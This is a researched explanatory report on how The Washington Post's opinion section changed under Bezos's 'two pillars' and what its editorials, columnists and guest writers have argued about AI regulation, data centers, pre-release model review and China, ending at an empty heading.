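# The Washington Post's editorials and opinion columns on AI risk and regulation

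## Who speaks for The Washington Post on its opinion pages, and what changed in 2025?

The Washington Post is a daily newspaper in Washington, D.C., founded in 1877 and owned by Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Its opinion section has published many articles on how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, whether government should regulate it, and how the United States should compete with China over it. In February 2025 Bezos told the section to defend "personal liberties and free markets". The opinion editor resigned, a successor arrived that summer, and many of the section's best-known writers left. Post opinion articles on AI from before and after these changes may therefore have little in common.

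### Editorials, columns, guest essays and news

An editorial is an unsigned article that states the newspaper's own position. The editorial board, a group of opinion editors and writers, decides what each one will argue. *The Post's View*, The Washington Post's description of the process as of 2020, defines editorials as the views of the Post "as an institution" and says board members settle those views by debate, taking into account their positions in earlier editorials. At the time, Charles Lane specialised in economic policy and trade, Stephen Stromberg in energy and other federal policy, and Molly Roberts in technology and society.

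A signed column gives the views of the regular writer who wrote it. A signed guest essay, or op-ed, comes from an outsider, and the paper prints it without endorsing it. A separate staff produces news stories. Reporters take no part in the editorial board's discussions, and board members have no role in news coverage. The Washington Post calls this separation "solemn and complete" in its published standards. The standards also allow interpretation in the news pages under the label "Analysis", so a Post article that assesses an AI bill may be neither an editorial nor a column.

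The labels matter because quoting a columnist or guest writer as "The Washington Post" can reverse the paper's position, as it would have in two cases. On October 25, 2024, the Post announced that it would endorse nobody for president. The same day, it published *The Post blundered by not endorsing a candidate. Especially this year* (Marcus, 2024), in which Ruth Marcus, a columnist with 40 years at the paper, called the decision "tragically flawed". In the summer of 2025, the Post ran a guest essay by Jeanine Pirro, President Trump's choice for chief federal prosecutor in Washington. The media critic Dan Kennedy pointed out that the board had published an editorial against her appointment three months earlier.

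The owner has authority over the opinion pages. Washington City Paper, a local news outlet, says owners can use the editorial page for their own views if they want to, but more often a group of writers works out its own. At the Post, the writers mostly decided the page's views until late 2024.

### The section under David Shipley

David Shipley was running the opinion section by 2022. *WaPo Opinion names six to leadership team* (Ahmed, 2022) reprints a December 2022 staff announcement that describes the section's structure under him. Karen Tumulty, a former political correspondent, led the editorial board, with Stromberg as her deputy. Mary Duenwald and David Von Drehle led the columnists and their editors. Editorials and columns therefore had separate managers, who all reported to Shipley.

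Shipley wanted a wider range of opinion in the section. In Editor & Publisher's *Opinion section at The Washington Post expands its roster*, he presented seven new contributors as a way to reach a broader readership. One of them, Jim Geraghty, was to write weekly about conservative politics. The Post's move to the right therefore began before Bezos's announcement, although Shipley was adding voices and had no rule excluding any.

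Before the presidential election, the board planned to endorse Kamala Harris, but Bezos stopped it, according to a story by the Post's own news staff that Pan-African News Wire (2024) republished. Two board members told the reporters anonymously that Shipley had not shown the text of the endorsement to the full board before the publisher, Will Lewis, announced that there would be none. So the debate that was supposed to produce the paper's position had not fully taken place.

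David Hoffman, who had just accepted a Pulitzer Prize, left the board within days. Roberts did too, according to Semafor's *More editorial board members resign at Washington Post*, and 20 columnists signed a protest. Her departure is the most relevant to AI because technology had been her subject on the board. Seven members remained: Shipley, Lane, Stromberg, Duenwald, James Hohmann, Eduardo Porter and Keith Richburg.

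Lane soon left too, becoming deputy editor of The Free Press after 25 years at the Post, as TheWrap's *Washington Post Deputy Opinion Editor Bolts for Bari Weiss' Free Press* reported. Stromberg later moved to The New York Times. The Times's announcement, in Talking Biz News' *NYT Opinion hires Stromberg as editor for politics, economics*, credits him with a prize-winning editorial written during the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Neither man's new employer cited the endorsement as his reason for moving.

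### The two pillars

On February 26, 2025, Bezos sent the staff a note, which TheWrap's *Washington Post Opinion Editor Quits as Jeff Bezos Sets New Focus* printed in full. He wrote that the opinion pages would now publish daily "in support and defense of two pillars: personal liberties and free markets." They would cover other topics too, "but viewpoints opposing those pillars will be left to be published by others."

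Jeff Bezos defended the change by arguing that a newspaper with a local monopoly might once have thought it a service to bring readers every view, but that "the internet does that job" now, as quoted in IMI's *Washington Post announces new editor of opinions desk overhauled by Jeff Bezos*. In a passage GeekWire reproduced, he also argued that freedom is ethical because it "minimizes coercion" and practical because it drives invention and prosperity.

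Bezos's rule covers the opinion pages as a whole, including columns and guest essays, which are supposed to represent only their writers' views. Newspaper owners have long set the position of unsigned editorials, and doing so is ordinary. A column still does not state the paper's position, but since February 2025 it has had to fall within limits the owner set, which was not true when Marcus dissented in 2024. It is hard to tell from the note how tight these limits are, because Bezos defined neither pillar and left the editor to judge when an argument for a regulation becomes an argument against free markets.

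Shipley had argued against the change, according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2025), and pointed out to Bezos that The Wall Street Journal's strongly pro-market pages had followed a similar policy for decades. Bezos offered him the chance to lead the new section anyway. Shipley could not answer "hell yes", according to Bezos's account quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), and he resigned.

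Critics attacked the decision at once, but few of them denied that Bezos was entitled to make it. Nieman Lab's *Jeff Bezos declares opinions questioning "free markets" no longer welcome* (2025) grants that the owners of American newspapers "get final say" over opinion pages, but objects that Bezos had insisted only months earlier that he would never let his personal interests influence what the Post published. Eugene Meyer, who bought the Post in 1933, had set a similar standard, writing that its duty was to its readers and the public "and not to the private interests of its owners". The paper still listed that principle among its standards in 2020. Whether the two pillars breach it depends on whether they reflect Bezos's convictions or his interests, which is impossible to tell from the note alone.

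### Adam O'Neal's year

Duenwald ran the section in the interim. In June 2025 the Post named Adam O'Neal, 33, as opinion editor. He had been Washington correspondent of The Economist, executive editor of the conservative magazine The Dispatch and an editorial writer at The Wall Street Journal, according to Roush (2025), in *The Economist's O'Neal to become Washington Post opinion editor*. Shipley had named the Journal as the paper already doing what Bezos wanted.

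O'Neal said in an introductory video that the section would be "stalwart advocates of free markets and personal liberties" and "unapologetically patriotic, too", with a philosophy rooted in "fundamental optimism" about the country's future, according to Reilly's *The Washington Post has a new Opinion editor*. He added patriotism and optimism to the stated mission, although Bezos's note had also been warmly patriotic. On July 14, his first day, he repeated the message about liberties and markets in an email to staff, according to Fox News' *Washington Post's new opinion editor promises ambitious changes*. Lewis had meanwhile told employees who did not "feel aligned" with the company's plan to think again about taking a buyout, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2025).

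O'Neal later gave a commercial reason for the new direction. He told an interviewer from the libertarian magazine Reason that he wanted to keep existing subscribers and also win over people like his father, who "just wouldn't have trusted" the Post. Mediaite's *Washington Post Opinion Editor Resigns After One Year* quotes the exchange.

The departures had begun before he came, for different reasons. Marcus resigned in March 2025 after Lewis killed a critical column of hers, though the paper had printed her dissent five months earlier. Eugene Robinson, another Pulitzer winner, left in April, citing the "significant shift" in the section's mission, according to Poynter. Jonathan Capehart, a former board member, left that summer. In *Washington Post writer quits*, published by the conservative site The Western Journal, he says that Bezos had changed the section, "as is his right", and that after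 the choice of a new leader there was "just not going to be any room for a voice like mine."

The Post fired columnist Karen Attiah in September 2025 over social media posts she made after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. She had written for the paper for more than a decade on race, culture, gender and human rights, according to WTOP's *Post columnist 'had to fight back' after being fired* (2026). In August 2026 an arbitrator ordered the Post to rehire her, according to Raw Story's *Bezo's WaPo humiliated as it's ordered to rehire columnist* (2026), a partisan account that relies on The New York Times for this fact.

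Some hostile accounts overstate what happened. In Bode, Masnick and Cushing's *washington post*, the Techdirt blog's collected stories about the newspaper, Karl Bode writes that Bezos and his managers "fired all of the paper's black columnists". They fired Attiah, but Robinson and Capehart, who are also Black, chose to leave and explained why. One could argue that the new policy drove them out, and Capehart comes close to that view, but that is different from saying they were fired.

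*Fare thee well, Adam O'Neal*, by Margaret Sullivan, another critic and the Post's former media columnist, has the fullest list of those who left. Erik Wemple went to The New York Times. Tumulty, who had once led the board, and Monica Hesse returned to the Post's news staff. E.J. Dionne had also left. Sullivan's verdict that O'Neal "wrecked" the section is her opinion, but the moves are easy to check. Josh Tyrangiel, who wrote about AI for the section, left too.

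Their replacements are harder to identify, because nothing links a particular new hire to a particular departure. The columnists who appeared with O'Neal on the section's podcast in 2026 included Carine Hajjar, Kate Andrews, Dominic Pino and Jason Willick, and most of that group were recent hires.

James Hohmann is the main link between the old section and the new one. He was one of the seven who stayed on the board after the endorsement affair, and he was deputy opinion editor under O'Neal. He was also a regular host of the podcast "Make It Make Sense", a weekday show of commentary and interviews. Rephonic's *Make It Make Sense*, an episode listing, includes AI and data centers among the show's frequent topics. The April 10, 2026, episode was titled "AI paranoia becomes unhinged", according to TuneIn's *Make It Make Sense*.

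That title is a fair sign of the hosts' mood, but it is not an editorial. The podcast is easy to mistake for one because 404 Media's *At Least We Know the Washington Post Isn't Buying Views* describes it as featuring the editorial board. Board members speaking on a podcast have not agreed on a text, and what Hohmann says there is closer to a column. The article also mocks the show for its tiny audience and repeats a report by the newsletter Status that the Post spent $80,000 on equipment, but neither point bears on the Post's position on AI.

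O'Neal announced his exit on July 31, 2026, and left a month later. His farewell memo, obtained by Katz (2026) in *Washington Post Opinion Editor Adam O'Neal to Step Down After One Year*, claimed "dramatic changes", audience gains and a "sustainable footing". Jeff D'Onofrio called the section "more balanced" than ever. He had replaced Lewis in February as acting publisher, and *Washington Post Names Jeff D'Onofrio Publisher and CEO* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that he got the job permanently in September. Staff members who spoke anonymously to Status were relieved to see O'Neal go, and one said his own hires were "basically revolting against him". Both sides had an interest in the story they told. O'Neal cited family reasons for leaving. Sullivan mentions insiders who thought Bezos's company had fired him, but she presents this as speculation.

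Mark Lasswell became interim editor, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Opinion Staffers Reportedly 'Relieved' as Editor Adam O'Neal Quietly Exits*. He was already an op-ed editor at the Post in 2020, under Shipley's predecessor. Bezos's two pillars remained in place after O'Neal left.

### What the pillars imply for AI

A reader could guess a good deal about the editorials from Bezos's note alone. A rule on AI compels companies to do something, which is coercion in Bezos's sense, and complying takes time, which slows invention. Both of his arguments for freedom therefore count against a new rule, and whoever proposes one has to show that its benefits outweigh these drawbacks. The guess is most likely to be right about the most restrictive measures. One is compulsory pre-release review, in which the government tests a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time),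 or gets access to it, before the public can use it. Another is a data center moratorium, a temporary ban on building the server facilities that train and run AI.

The pillars are a weaker guide to other questions. A pro-market page would probably like preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on AI, because it would spare companies a patchwork of requirements. But some defenders of liberty would object because it would stop voters in a state from choosing their own rules. Limits on selling advanced chips to China conflict with free-market principles because they restrict trade, though O'Neal's patriotism might count in their favor. A commitment to personal liberties could even justify more law, if it restrained police or intelligence agencies that use AI to watch citizens.

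Bezos's two pillars also don't settle how dangerous AI is. Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, depends on what the technology will do, not on whether markets should be free. Most defenders of free markets accept laws against harming other people, so someone could hold to both pillars and still want the government to test a model that might help a terrorist make a pathogen. An editorial that dismissed the danger would need a further argument, about the evidence or the competence of regulators.

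The Post's position on AI subsidies would be a better test than its position on regulation of whether its editorials follow Bezos's free-market principles or his financial interests. Bezos has invested in AI, so opposition to AI rules would fit both equally well. But a consistent free-market editorial page would oppose tax breaks for data centers even when AI companies stood to gain from them.

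## What have the Post's editorials said about AI regulation, AI danger and China?

Since the summer of 2025, the Post's editorial board has opposed every AI restriction it is known to have discussed. Whether the board of 2023 and 2024 would have disagreed is harder to establish than the paper's critics assume. Robinson (2026), in *The Bezos Post Editorial Page Has Become a Mouthpiece for Pro-Billionaire Propaganda*, reviewed a year of editorials for the left-wing magazine The Nation and concluded that a paper "previously known as center-left" had become "as hard-right on economics as The Wall Street Journal". He gives plenty of evidence for the board's current economic views, including its opposition to minimum wage increases, rent control and the Railway Safety Act, a response to the 2023 chemical spill in East Palestine, Ohio. But he quotes no AI editorial from 2023 or 2024.

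Searches found no Post editorial on the 2023 Senate hearings, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 or SB 1047, California's AI safety bill of 2024. This is only weak evidence that the Post published none, because its archive is behind a paywall and digests such as Associated Press' *Editorial Roundup* (2026) carry only excerpts. The editorial board's view on AI has likely changed, given how much its membership and general politics changed, but nobody has yet compared old and new AI editorials to show it.

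### Trump's AI plans, power prices and state laws

The first AI editorial of the new period appeared on July 27, 2025, less than two weeks after O'Neal started work. Tucker (2025), writing for the media watchdog FAIR, reports that it "hailed" President Trump's investment in AI. He gives none of the board's reasons, and "investment" could mean either private money that Trump had attracted or public money. Only praise for private money would fit easily with a free-market editorial page.

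Two editorials that autumn dealt with the electricity AI needs. On October 15 the board called the military's plan for a new generation of small nuclear reactors an "excellent idea". On October 31 it criticised Mikie Sherrill, the Democratic candidate for governor of New Jersey, for proposing a one-year freeze on utility rates, which had risen 22 percent. The board doubted that politicians would run a power company better than its managers do, and warned that forcing prices down "could mean delaying needed upgrades to energy infrastructure". Most economists would accept that price controls discourage investment, but Tucker complains that the argument leaves out who pays for the upgrades. When a grid has no spare capacity, households share the cost of the new lines and plants that data centers require. He cites a Virginia state study which found that the centers' demand "will likely increase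 system costs for all customers", and a Bloomberg analysis which found that wholesale prices in some areas near data centers were 267 percent higher than five years earlier.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at preempting state AI laws. Congress had recently failed to pass a moratorium on such laws, and California had just enacted several, including SB 53 (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). A search found no Post editorial on the order, so we can only guess at the board's position on preemption. Even if the board supported preemption, it might have objected to Trump pursuing it by executive order after Congress had declined to legislate.

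### Sanders and the data center moratorium

The board's most heated editorials are about Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who wants to halt construction of AI data centers. Most of the available quotations from these editorials come from hostile writers, who picked the rudest lines.

The editorial "Bernie Sanders' worst idea yet" came out early in 2026, apparently before Sanders had introduced a bill. According to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, the Post's editorial board praised the "mind-blowing amounts of information" that data centers can process, complained of "AI doomerism" among politicians, and accused Sanders and others of "fearmongering" about water use and environmental damage. The board said Sanders ought to "be ecstatic about how much AI can help workers." It also said a ban "would make the Luddites look good", a line that The Patriot Post's *The Data Center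 Conundrum* quotes with approval. The board has repeatedly referred to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s.

Sanders announced his bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on March 25, 2026. The press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called for "a reasonable pause" in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity", and Sanders argued that Congress was far behind in understanding the technology. The board replied the same day with "Bernie Sanders doubles down on his dumbest idea". Its subheading, quoted in infojubjub's *AI Data Centers Face Federal Moratorium Push* (2026), says that a moratorium would make AI "more expensive for everyone". Truthdig's *One Year Later* (2026), a long attack on O'Neal's section, quotes the board as placing Sanders in "the lunatic fringe" and calling him "the leading Luddite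 of the 2020s". Robinson says the board also likened him to someone who opposed the invention of the lightbulb.

The argument about price is sound, because the price of computing will rise if demand keeps growing and nobody may build more of it. But how much this counts against the bill depends on how long the pause would last, and accounts differ. Truthdig describes a two-year moratorium. *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill*, an online defense of the bill that goes through its text, says the pause ends as soon as Congress enacts any one of eight kinds of law. One would stop utilities from raising household prices because of data centers. A second would require developers to consult residents, and a third would forbid the use of taxpayers' money to build private AI data centers.

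On that reading, the bill's ban is mainly a threat meant to make Congress legislate. It still carries a risk, since a deadlocked Congress would leave the ban in place indefinitely. But a free-market editorial board could support the ban on public money on principle while rejecting the pause, and none of the critics or admirers who quote these editorials reports that the Post's board did. Robinson goes further and says the board does "not even bother to discuss" the worries about energy that drive the opposition. That is a little unfair, since the board did mention environmental worries, calling them fearmongering, and had already given its view of power prices in the New Jersey editorial.

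In early April somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a Democratic councilor in Indianapolis who supported a data center in his district, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS." Nobody was hurt. The board wrote that the attack showed how opposition to AI "can metastasize into an irrational frenzy", and that "deranged Luddites" had turned to violence before. The board was right to condemn the shooting, but its editorial also calls the whole movement against data centers "mob-like", and a single gunman is poor evidence for that. Truthdig cites a poll by the news outlet Heatmap in which at least seven in ten Americans said they would oppose a data center near their homes. Any movement that large, for or against data centers, will contain some violent people.

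The first quoted editorial to mention China ran later that month, after Sanders invited two Chinese academics to an event at the Capitol. The board said they urged Americans "to slow-roll our pursuit of artificial intelligence" and wrote, "Of course that's what Beijing wants Washington to do." It also said Sanders was as naive as he had been in the Cold War, when he was friendly to the Soviets, the Sandinistas and Fidel Castro.

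Truthdig reads this as an attempt to brand doubts about data centers as anti-American, though the passage it quotes is about the pace of AI in general. Beijing may well want the United States to slow down, and that is a good reason to be suspicious of advice from people who answer to Beijing. But the board hasn't shown that the advice is wrong, because a slowdown that both countries observed could benefit both. To rule that out, the board would have to argue that China would cheat or that no one could check whether it had. According to its defender, Sanders's bill addresses part of this problem by banning shipments of data center hardware to any country without comparable laws. China could still build with its own hardware, and the board's case is stronger on that point.

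### The May 2026 editorial on pre-release review

The Post's editorial board objected even to the draft executive order that Trump was due to sign on May 21, 2026, which was much milder than a data center moratorium. This objection is better evidence of how much regulation the board will tolerate, because a free-market page could be expected to oppose a moratorium. Under the draft, AI companies would have voluntarily shown their frontier models to a group of national security agencies up to 90 days before release. A clearinghouse run jointly by government and industry would have found and patched weaknesses in the country's digital infrastructure before an adversary could use them. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.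 Trump said he did not want to endanger the American lead: "We're leading China, we're leading everybody".

The board called the decision "prudent". Most of what is known of the editorial's text comes from quotations by two writers who disagreed with the board, in The Glittering Eye's blog post *Who Should Regulate What?* and in *This Week's TACO*, an issue of Nonzero, a newsletter on politics and technology.

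The editorial board conceded that AI "poses real cybersecurity risks", which government should handle "with care and precision". But it warned that the review, though voluntary on paper, "could have hardened into a government chokepoint on U.S. AI development". The board thought companies might lose the choice of whether to take part, and the review might spread from cybersecurity to "more nebulous 'safety' concerns favored by advocacy groups." It argued that such a "bureaucratic review regime" would erode "America's edge".

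The board's argument depends on its prediction that the exchange would not stay voluntary, since hardly anyone would object to one that did. The board supported this prediction by pointing to people who openly wanted more. More than 60 Trump allies, organised as Humans First and backed by Steve Bannon, had written to the president asking for compulsory government approval of frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had said on television that models should reach the public only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to the advocacy group Encode. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, shared the board's view. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), which cites a Politico report, he told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a de facto licensing regime and that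 a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points to a partial precedent in China, where regulators began with a light registry of algorithms and ended by withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology. The case shows that officials can come to use a registry to decide which products are allowed. The parallel is imperfect because Chinese companies had to register from the start and have little chance of resisting a regulator in court.

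But the draft, as quoted by Nonzero, said that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A president could override that clause by signing another order, so it doesn't refute the board. Still, making the scheme mandatory would have needed a further public decision, which opponents could have fought at the time. The demands from Humans First and Hassett can also be read the other way. When many people want compulsory approval, a working voluntary scheme may keep them from getting it.

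### Did the review harden?

On June 2, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version of the order. A Post news story reprinted by Jewish World Review describes it as largely the same as the earlier draft, still voluntary, with the preview cut from 90 days to 30. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer". *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* notes that Anthropic and Microsoft, which build or sell frontier models, welcomed the order, so at least some of the companies the board wished to protect did not regard it as a chokepoint.

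The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), notes that Section 3(c) of the signed order again rules out compulsory licensing but also sets up a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A compulsory system would need such a benchmark. The center considers the benchmark a merit of the order, but a member of the Post's board could cite it as proof that the government was laying the groundwork for licensing.

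Ten days later, on June 12, the government did block a company's models when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced ones. They did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026 a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, judged that the result amounted to licensing in practice. Sacks, joined by the board, had warned of this in nearly the same words in May.

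The board was right to fear a chokepoint, but it came from export controls, not from the review the board opposed. The Commerce Department already had the power to impose those controls before Trump signed the order, and could have done the same thing on the same day if he had followed the board's advice and never signed. The department also used the controls after Anthropic had released the models, whereas the review concerns the weeks before release. OpenAI's case is closer to what the board described, since the government asked and the company complied. A request is hard to refuse when it comes from a government that can take products off the market, but that pressure comes from the government's other powers, not from the voluntary review.

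Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), published before the withdrawal, offers a better account of the danger. It argues that the June order continued Trump's habit of governing by broad executive discretion. If discretion is the problem, a free-market board has a reason to want more law, specifically a statute that says which models the government may stop, on what evidence, for how long, and with what right of appeal. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days under a power that had no such terms for AI.

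The editorial's last step, about the American lead, is the least developed in the surviving quotations. A preview delays a product's release. It doesn't stop the company from training the next model or using the finished one internally, so a 30-day wait hurts sales and delays customers more than it slows research. A 90-day wait would have done more damage, and an open-ended review that spread to vague safety questions could do a great deal. The argument about the American lead therefore depends almost entirely on the prediction before it.

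### The case for compulsory testing

Supporters of compulsory tests start from the board's own concession. They argue that if a new model can find weaknesses in power grids and banks, somebody should find and fix those weaknesses before the model goes on sale, and that a voluntary scheme fails when it matters most, if the company with the riskiest model declines to join. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* argues that the question is already decided in practice, because sufficiently capable models force even the firmest opponents of regulation to respond on national security grounds. It cites Trump, who on his first day back in office revoked Biden's order, which required companies to disclose their safety testing, and signed his own AI order 16 months later.

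Nonzero adds that doing nothing about AI is unusually risky. Lax workplace safety rules cost lives at particular workplaces, but an unregulated AI could help someone make a bioweapon and start a pandemic. The newsletter is also uneasy about review, because an administration with early access to the strongest models might use them to attack another country's infrastructure or to flood social media with persuasive bots before an election. In the passages that Nonzero and The Glittering Eye quote, the board worries about delay and bureaucracy instead, though one might expect a page committed to personal liberties to object to review on Nonzero's grounds.

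Hassett's comparison with drugs is the weakest part of the case for testing. A drug has a stated use, and a trial can show whether it works and what harm it does. A general-purpose model has many uses, and nobody can prove it safe for all of them. It is feasible to test for specific dangers, such as whether the model can break into a hardened network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. The June order's benchmark is this narrower kind of test, since it would identify a threshold of danger rather than prove a model safe. It would also address the board's complaint about "nebulous" concerns if the law listed the dangers to be tested for.

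The Glittering Eye rejects both the board's position and compulsory review. It argues that neither agencies nor Congress have the knowledge or speed to control frontier models in advance, and that even the engineers admit they do not understand what the systems have learned. It proposes strict liability, under which a victim would need to show only that a company's AI was involved and that harm followed, not that the company was negligent. Companies could then move as fast as they liked but would pay for the damage. This is arguably the most market-friendly of the proposals, since it puts a price on risk and requires nobody's permission. One reader of the blog noted that American courts generally do not allow such suits for purely economic losses. A larger problem is that the damage from a catastrophe would exceed anything a company could pay.

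### Danger, accountability and the missing editorials

The board has hinted at its view of existential risk but has made no known argument about it. It accepts that AI makes cyberattacks more dangerous, but otherwise it refers to "doomerism" and puts the word "safety" in quotation marks. Sanders's bill gave the safety of humanity as its purpose, so the board could have addressed that claim in March, but its replies on record are about cost and progress. The board assumes the disputed point when it compares AI to the lightbulb. Sanders is plainly wrong if AI is a technology like electric lighting, but he and the board disagree about whether it is.

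The known editorials say what government should not do to AI companies, but none addresses what the companies owe the public, whether through liability, outside audits or published safety tests. No known editorial opposes building data centers either. Truthdig quotes Paul Farhi, a former media reporter at the Post, who looked through six months of the opinion section and could not find "a single editorial or opinion column" against it.

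A search found no Post editorial on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one of the gaps where an editorial would have been most informative. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms that barred the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons without human oversight. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Duffy called this "a power play aimed at destroying the company" in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Both of the section's pillars gave the Post reason to side with Anthropic, since the government was punishing a private company over a contract that protected citizens from surveillance. The Post did run a signed piece defending the company, Lashinsky's *Anthropic is fighting a battle the country needs*.

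There is no known editorial on the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026 or on the call to slow down that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in September. The board's usual replies would fit Amodei badly. He builds frontier models, so it would be hard to call him a Luddite, and a slowdown would cost his own company money. The board could still argue that a slowdown would please Beijing, but it would then have to address whether the United States and China could slow down together, a question it passed over in April.

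## What have the Post's columnists and guest writers argued about AI?

The Post's signed articles have covered a wider range of AI topics than its known editorials. Two guest writers wrote directly about whether AI could endanger humanity, and the paper's first AI columnist was more interested in how government could use AI than in what it should do about AI.

### Josh Tyrangiel and the rebuilding of government

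Josh Tyrangiel, a former editor of Bloomberg Businessweek, was the Post's "first-ever AI columnist", according to *Josh Tyrangiel*, his speaker profile at Lyceum Agency. He was writing the column by March 2024 and had moved to The Atlantic by early 2026, when that magazine ran his cover story on AI and jobs. Searches found no announcement of the move or reason for it, so it shouldn't be counted as a protest against Bezos's two pillars.

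In his most sweeping column, from early 2024, Josh Tyrangiel urged the government to rebuild its agencies on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that delivered Covid-19 vaccines. He explained the model in an interview, PBS's *Josh Tyrangiel* (2024). General Gus Perna arrived in Washington to run the program with three colonels, no money and no plan. He had to coordinate drug makers, truckers, state agencies and hospitals, and to know how much plastic the country produced, because vaccines need vials. AI-driven software gathered thousands of data streams into an app that officials could use to make decisions.

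Tyrangiel wanted to try "Warp Speeding entire agencies and functions", a phrase The National Pulse's *WaPo* quotes from the column. At the tax agency, a chatbot could answer questions at any hour and in any language. In the food stamp program, he told PBS, people get 44 percent of eligibility decisions wrong, so software would only have to do better than that. He blamed both parties for the lack of progress, saying that Democrats protect federal jobs and many Republicans would rather prove that government doesn't work. Procurement rules make things worse because they are designed for a finished product, and good software is never finished.

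The comparison with Warp Speed is weaker than it looks, because Perna's software showed officials where supplies were, whereas a chatbot advising a taxpayer can give a fluent wrong answer that nobody checks. The vaccine program also had one goal that everybody understood and the urgency of an emergency. Tyrangiel was also unsure how much to hand over to AI. Early in the interview he said AI should organise information to help people make better decisions, but later he said the public would "for sure" accept machines making decisions about taxes and benefits, probably within a couple of years.

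His boldest proposal concerned veterans. He admitted that AI carried risks, but denied they were worse than "an average of 18 veterans killing themselves each day." He suggested that President Biden set a goal of halving that number in a year, partly through automated check-ins that would immediately pass anyone in distress to a human. But the comparison works only if the check-ins would prevent many of those deaths. The speed of the vaccine program is no evidence that they would, though the idea was worth testing in a trial.

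Tyrangiel also wanted regulation. "What are we waiting for?" he asked on PBS, and he hoped for a basic law on privacy and deepfakes by the end of 2024. He mentioned other people's proposals to control training data and to track advanced chips as governments track uranium. When his interviewer, Walter Isaacson, suggested that light regulation might explain America's lead, Tyrangiel doubted that the lead was secure and pointed to China and Abu Dhabi. He called Biden's October 2023 executive order "really smart". In the column he complained only that Biden's vision was "so small compared with the possibilities."

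The National Pulse, a right-wing site, attributed the column's argument to "WaPo" in its headline, but Tyrangiel was speaking only for himself.

### From the columns to *AI for Good*

Tyrangiel's book *AI for Good* came out in May 2026. He still uses Warp Speed and the tax agency as examples, but *Tech Broke Democracy With Social Media. AI Is Next*, a podcast interview from The Bulwark, also covers why such successes are so rare. The book's examples are more modest than what the column proposed. One is the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital system that uses software to detect sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that kills about 350,000 Americans a year. The software sorts patients into three risk levels and beeps to alert a doctor. In PBS's *AI for Good?* (2026), Tyrangiel says the hospital's sepsis deaths fell by 41 percent over a year, or by about a thousand. He acknowledges that the software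 accounts for only part of the fall, because the clinic was also training its staff to watch for sepsis.

He has become more critical of the companies. In 2024 he thought AI suffered from bad public relations. In *The Secret to Understanding AI*, an essay for The Atlantic on the book's themes, Tyrangiel (2026) says that the people who promise AI will cure cancer often run AI companies or want money from them. He describes the people who warn of extinction as "led by Elon Musk", and suspects Musk sued OpenAI to slow a competitor. That suspicion may be fair to Musk, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the warning, which also came from people with nothing to sell, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking.

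Tyrangiel took the book's guiding idea from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who told him to "imagine the tech without the tech companies". His own examples show how hard that is, because hospitals and schools can choose good uses for AI but still depend on the companies for the product. The Cleveland Clinic manages its beds with software from Palantir, a data company that many people distrust for its work with police and the military. The Indiana teacher he admires plans her lessons with a program that Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, built with OpenAI.

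Tyrangiel's views changed most on jobs. In 2024 he reported that most economists expected little disruption for three to five years, and he took some comfort from earlier inventions, such as the tractor, that had created jobs as well as destroying them. By 2026 he was giving equal weight to younger economists who thought AI might transform work within three to five years and push unemployment to 10 or 15 percent. Chief executives had told him privately that they would not mind if Congress regulated AI and paid for retraining. Isaacson objected that the job figures showed no crisis, and Tyrangiel agreed that they did not show one yet.

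### Megan McArdle on preparing for AI

Megan McArdle, a columnist with libertarian leanings, was more worried than Tyrangiel had been in 2024. Her May 6, 2025, column was headlined "If you haven't been worrying about AI, it's time to start preparing". Falls Church Independent's *Column by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes her as saying that most people answer questions about AI with "a blank stare or a shrug". She thought anyone whose job involves "words, data or ideas" should become an "AI prepper", someone who keeps an open mind, learns what the systems can do and works out how to use them to their advantage.

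Christopher Jones, who wrote the Falls Church article, took offense at McArdle's remark that AI produces "faster, cleaner copy" than journalists can. He pasted her column into ChatGPT and asked for a reply. In about five seconds, he had one that he thought came close to what a thoughtful journalist might write, so his experiment supports her claim at least on speed.

McArdle's advice is for individuals, which fits an opinion section devoted to personal liberty. It is sensible, but a worker who learns to use AI well can still lose her job if her employer needs half as many people. Preparing for that would take savings, retraining or public insurance, which McArdle's quoted advice doesn't cover. One column isn't enough to establish what she thinks of regulation.

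### The race with China

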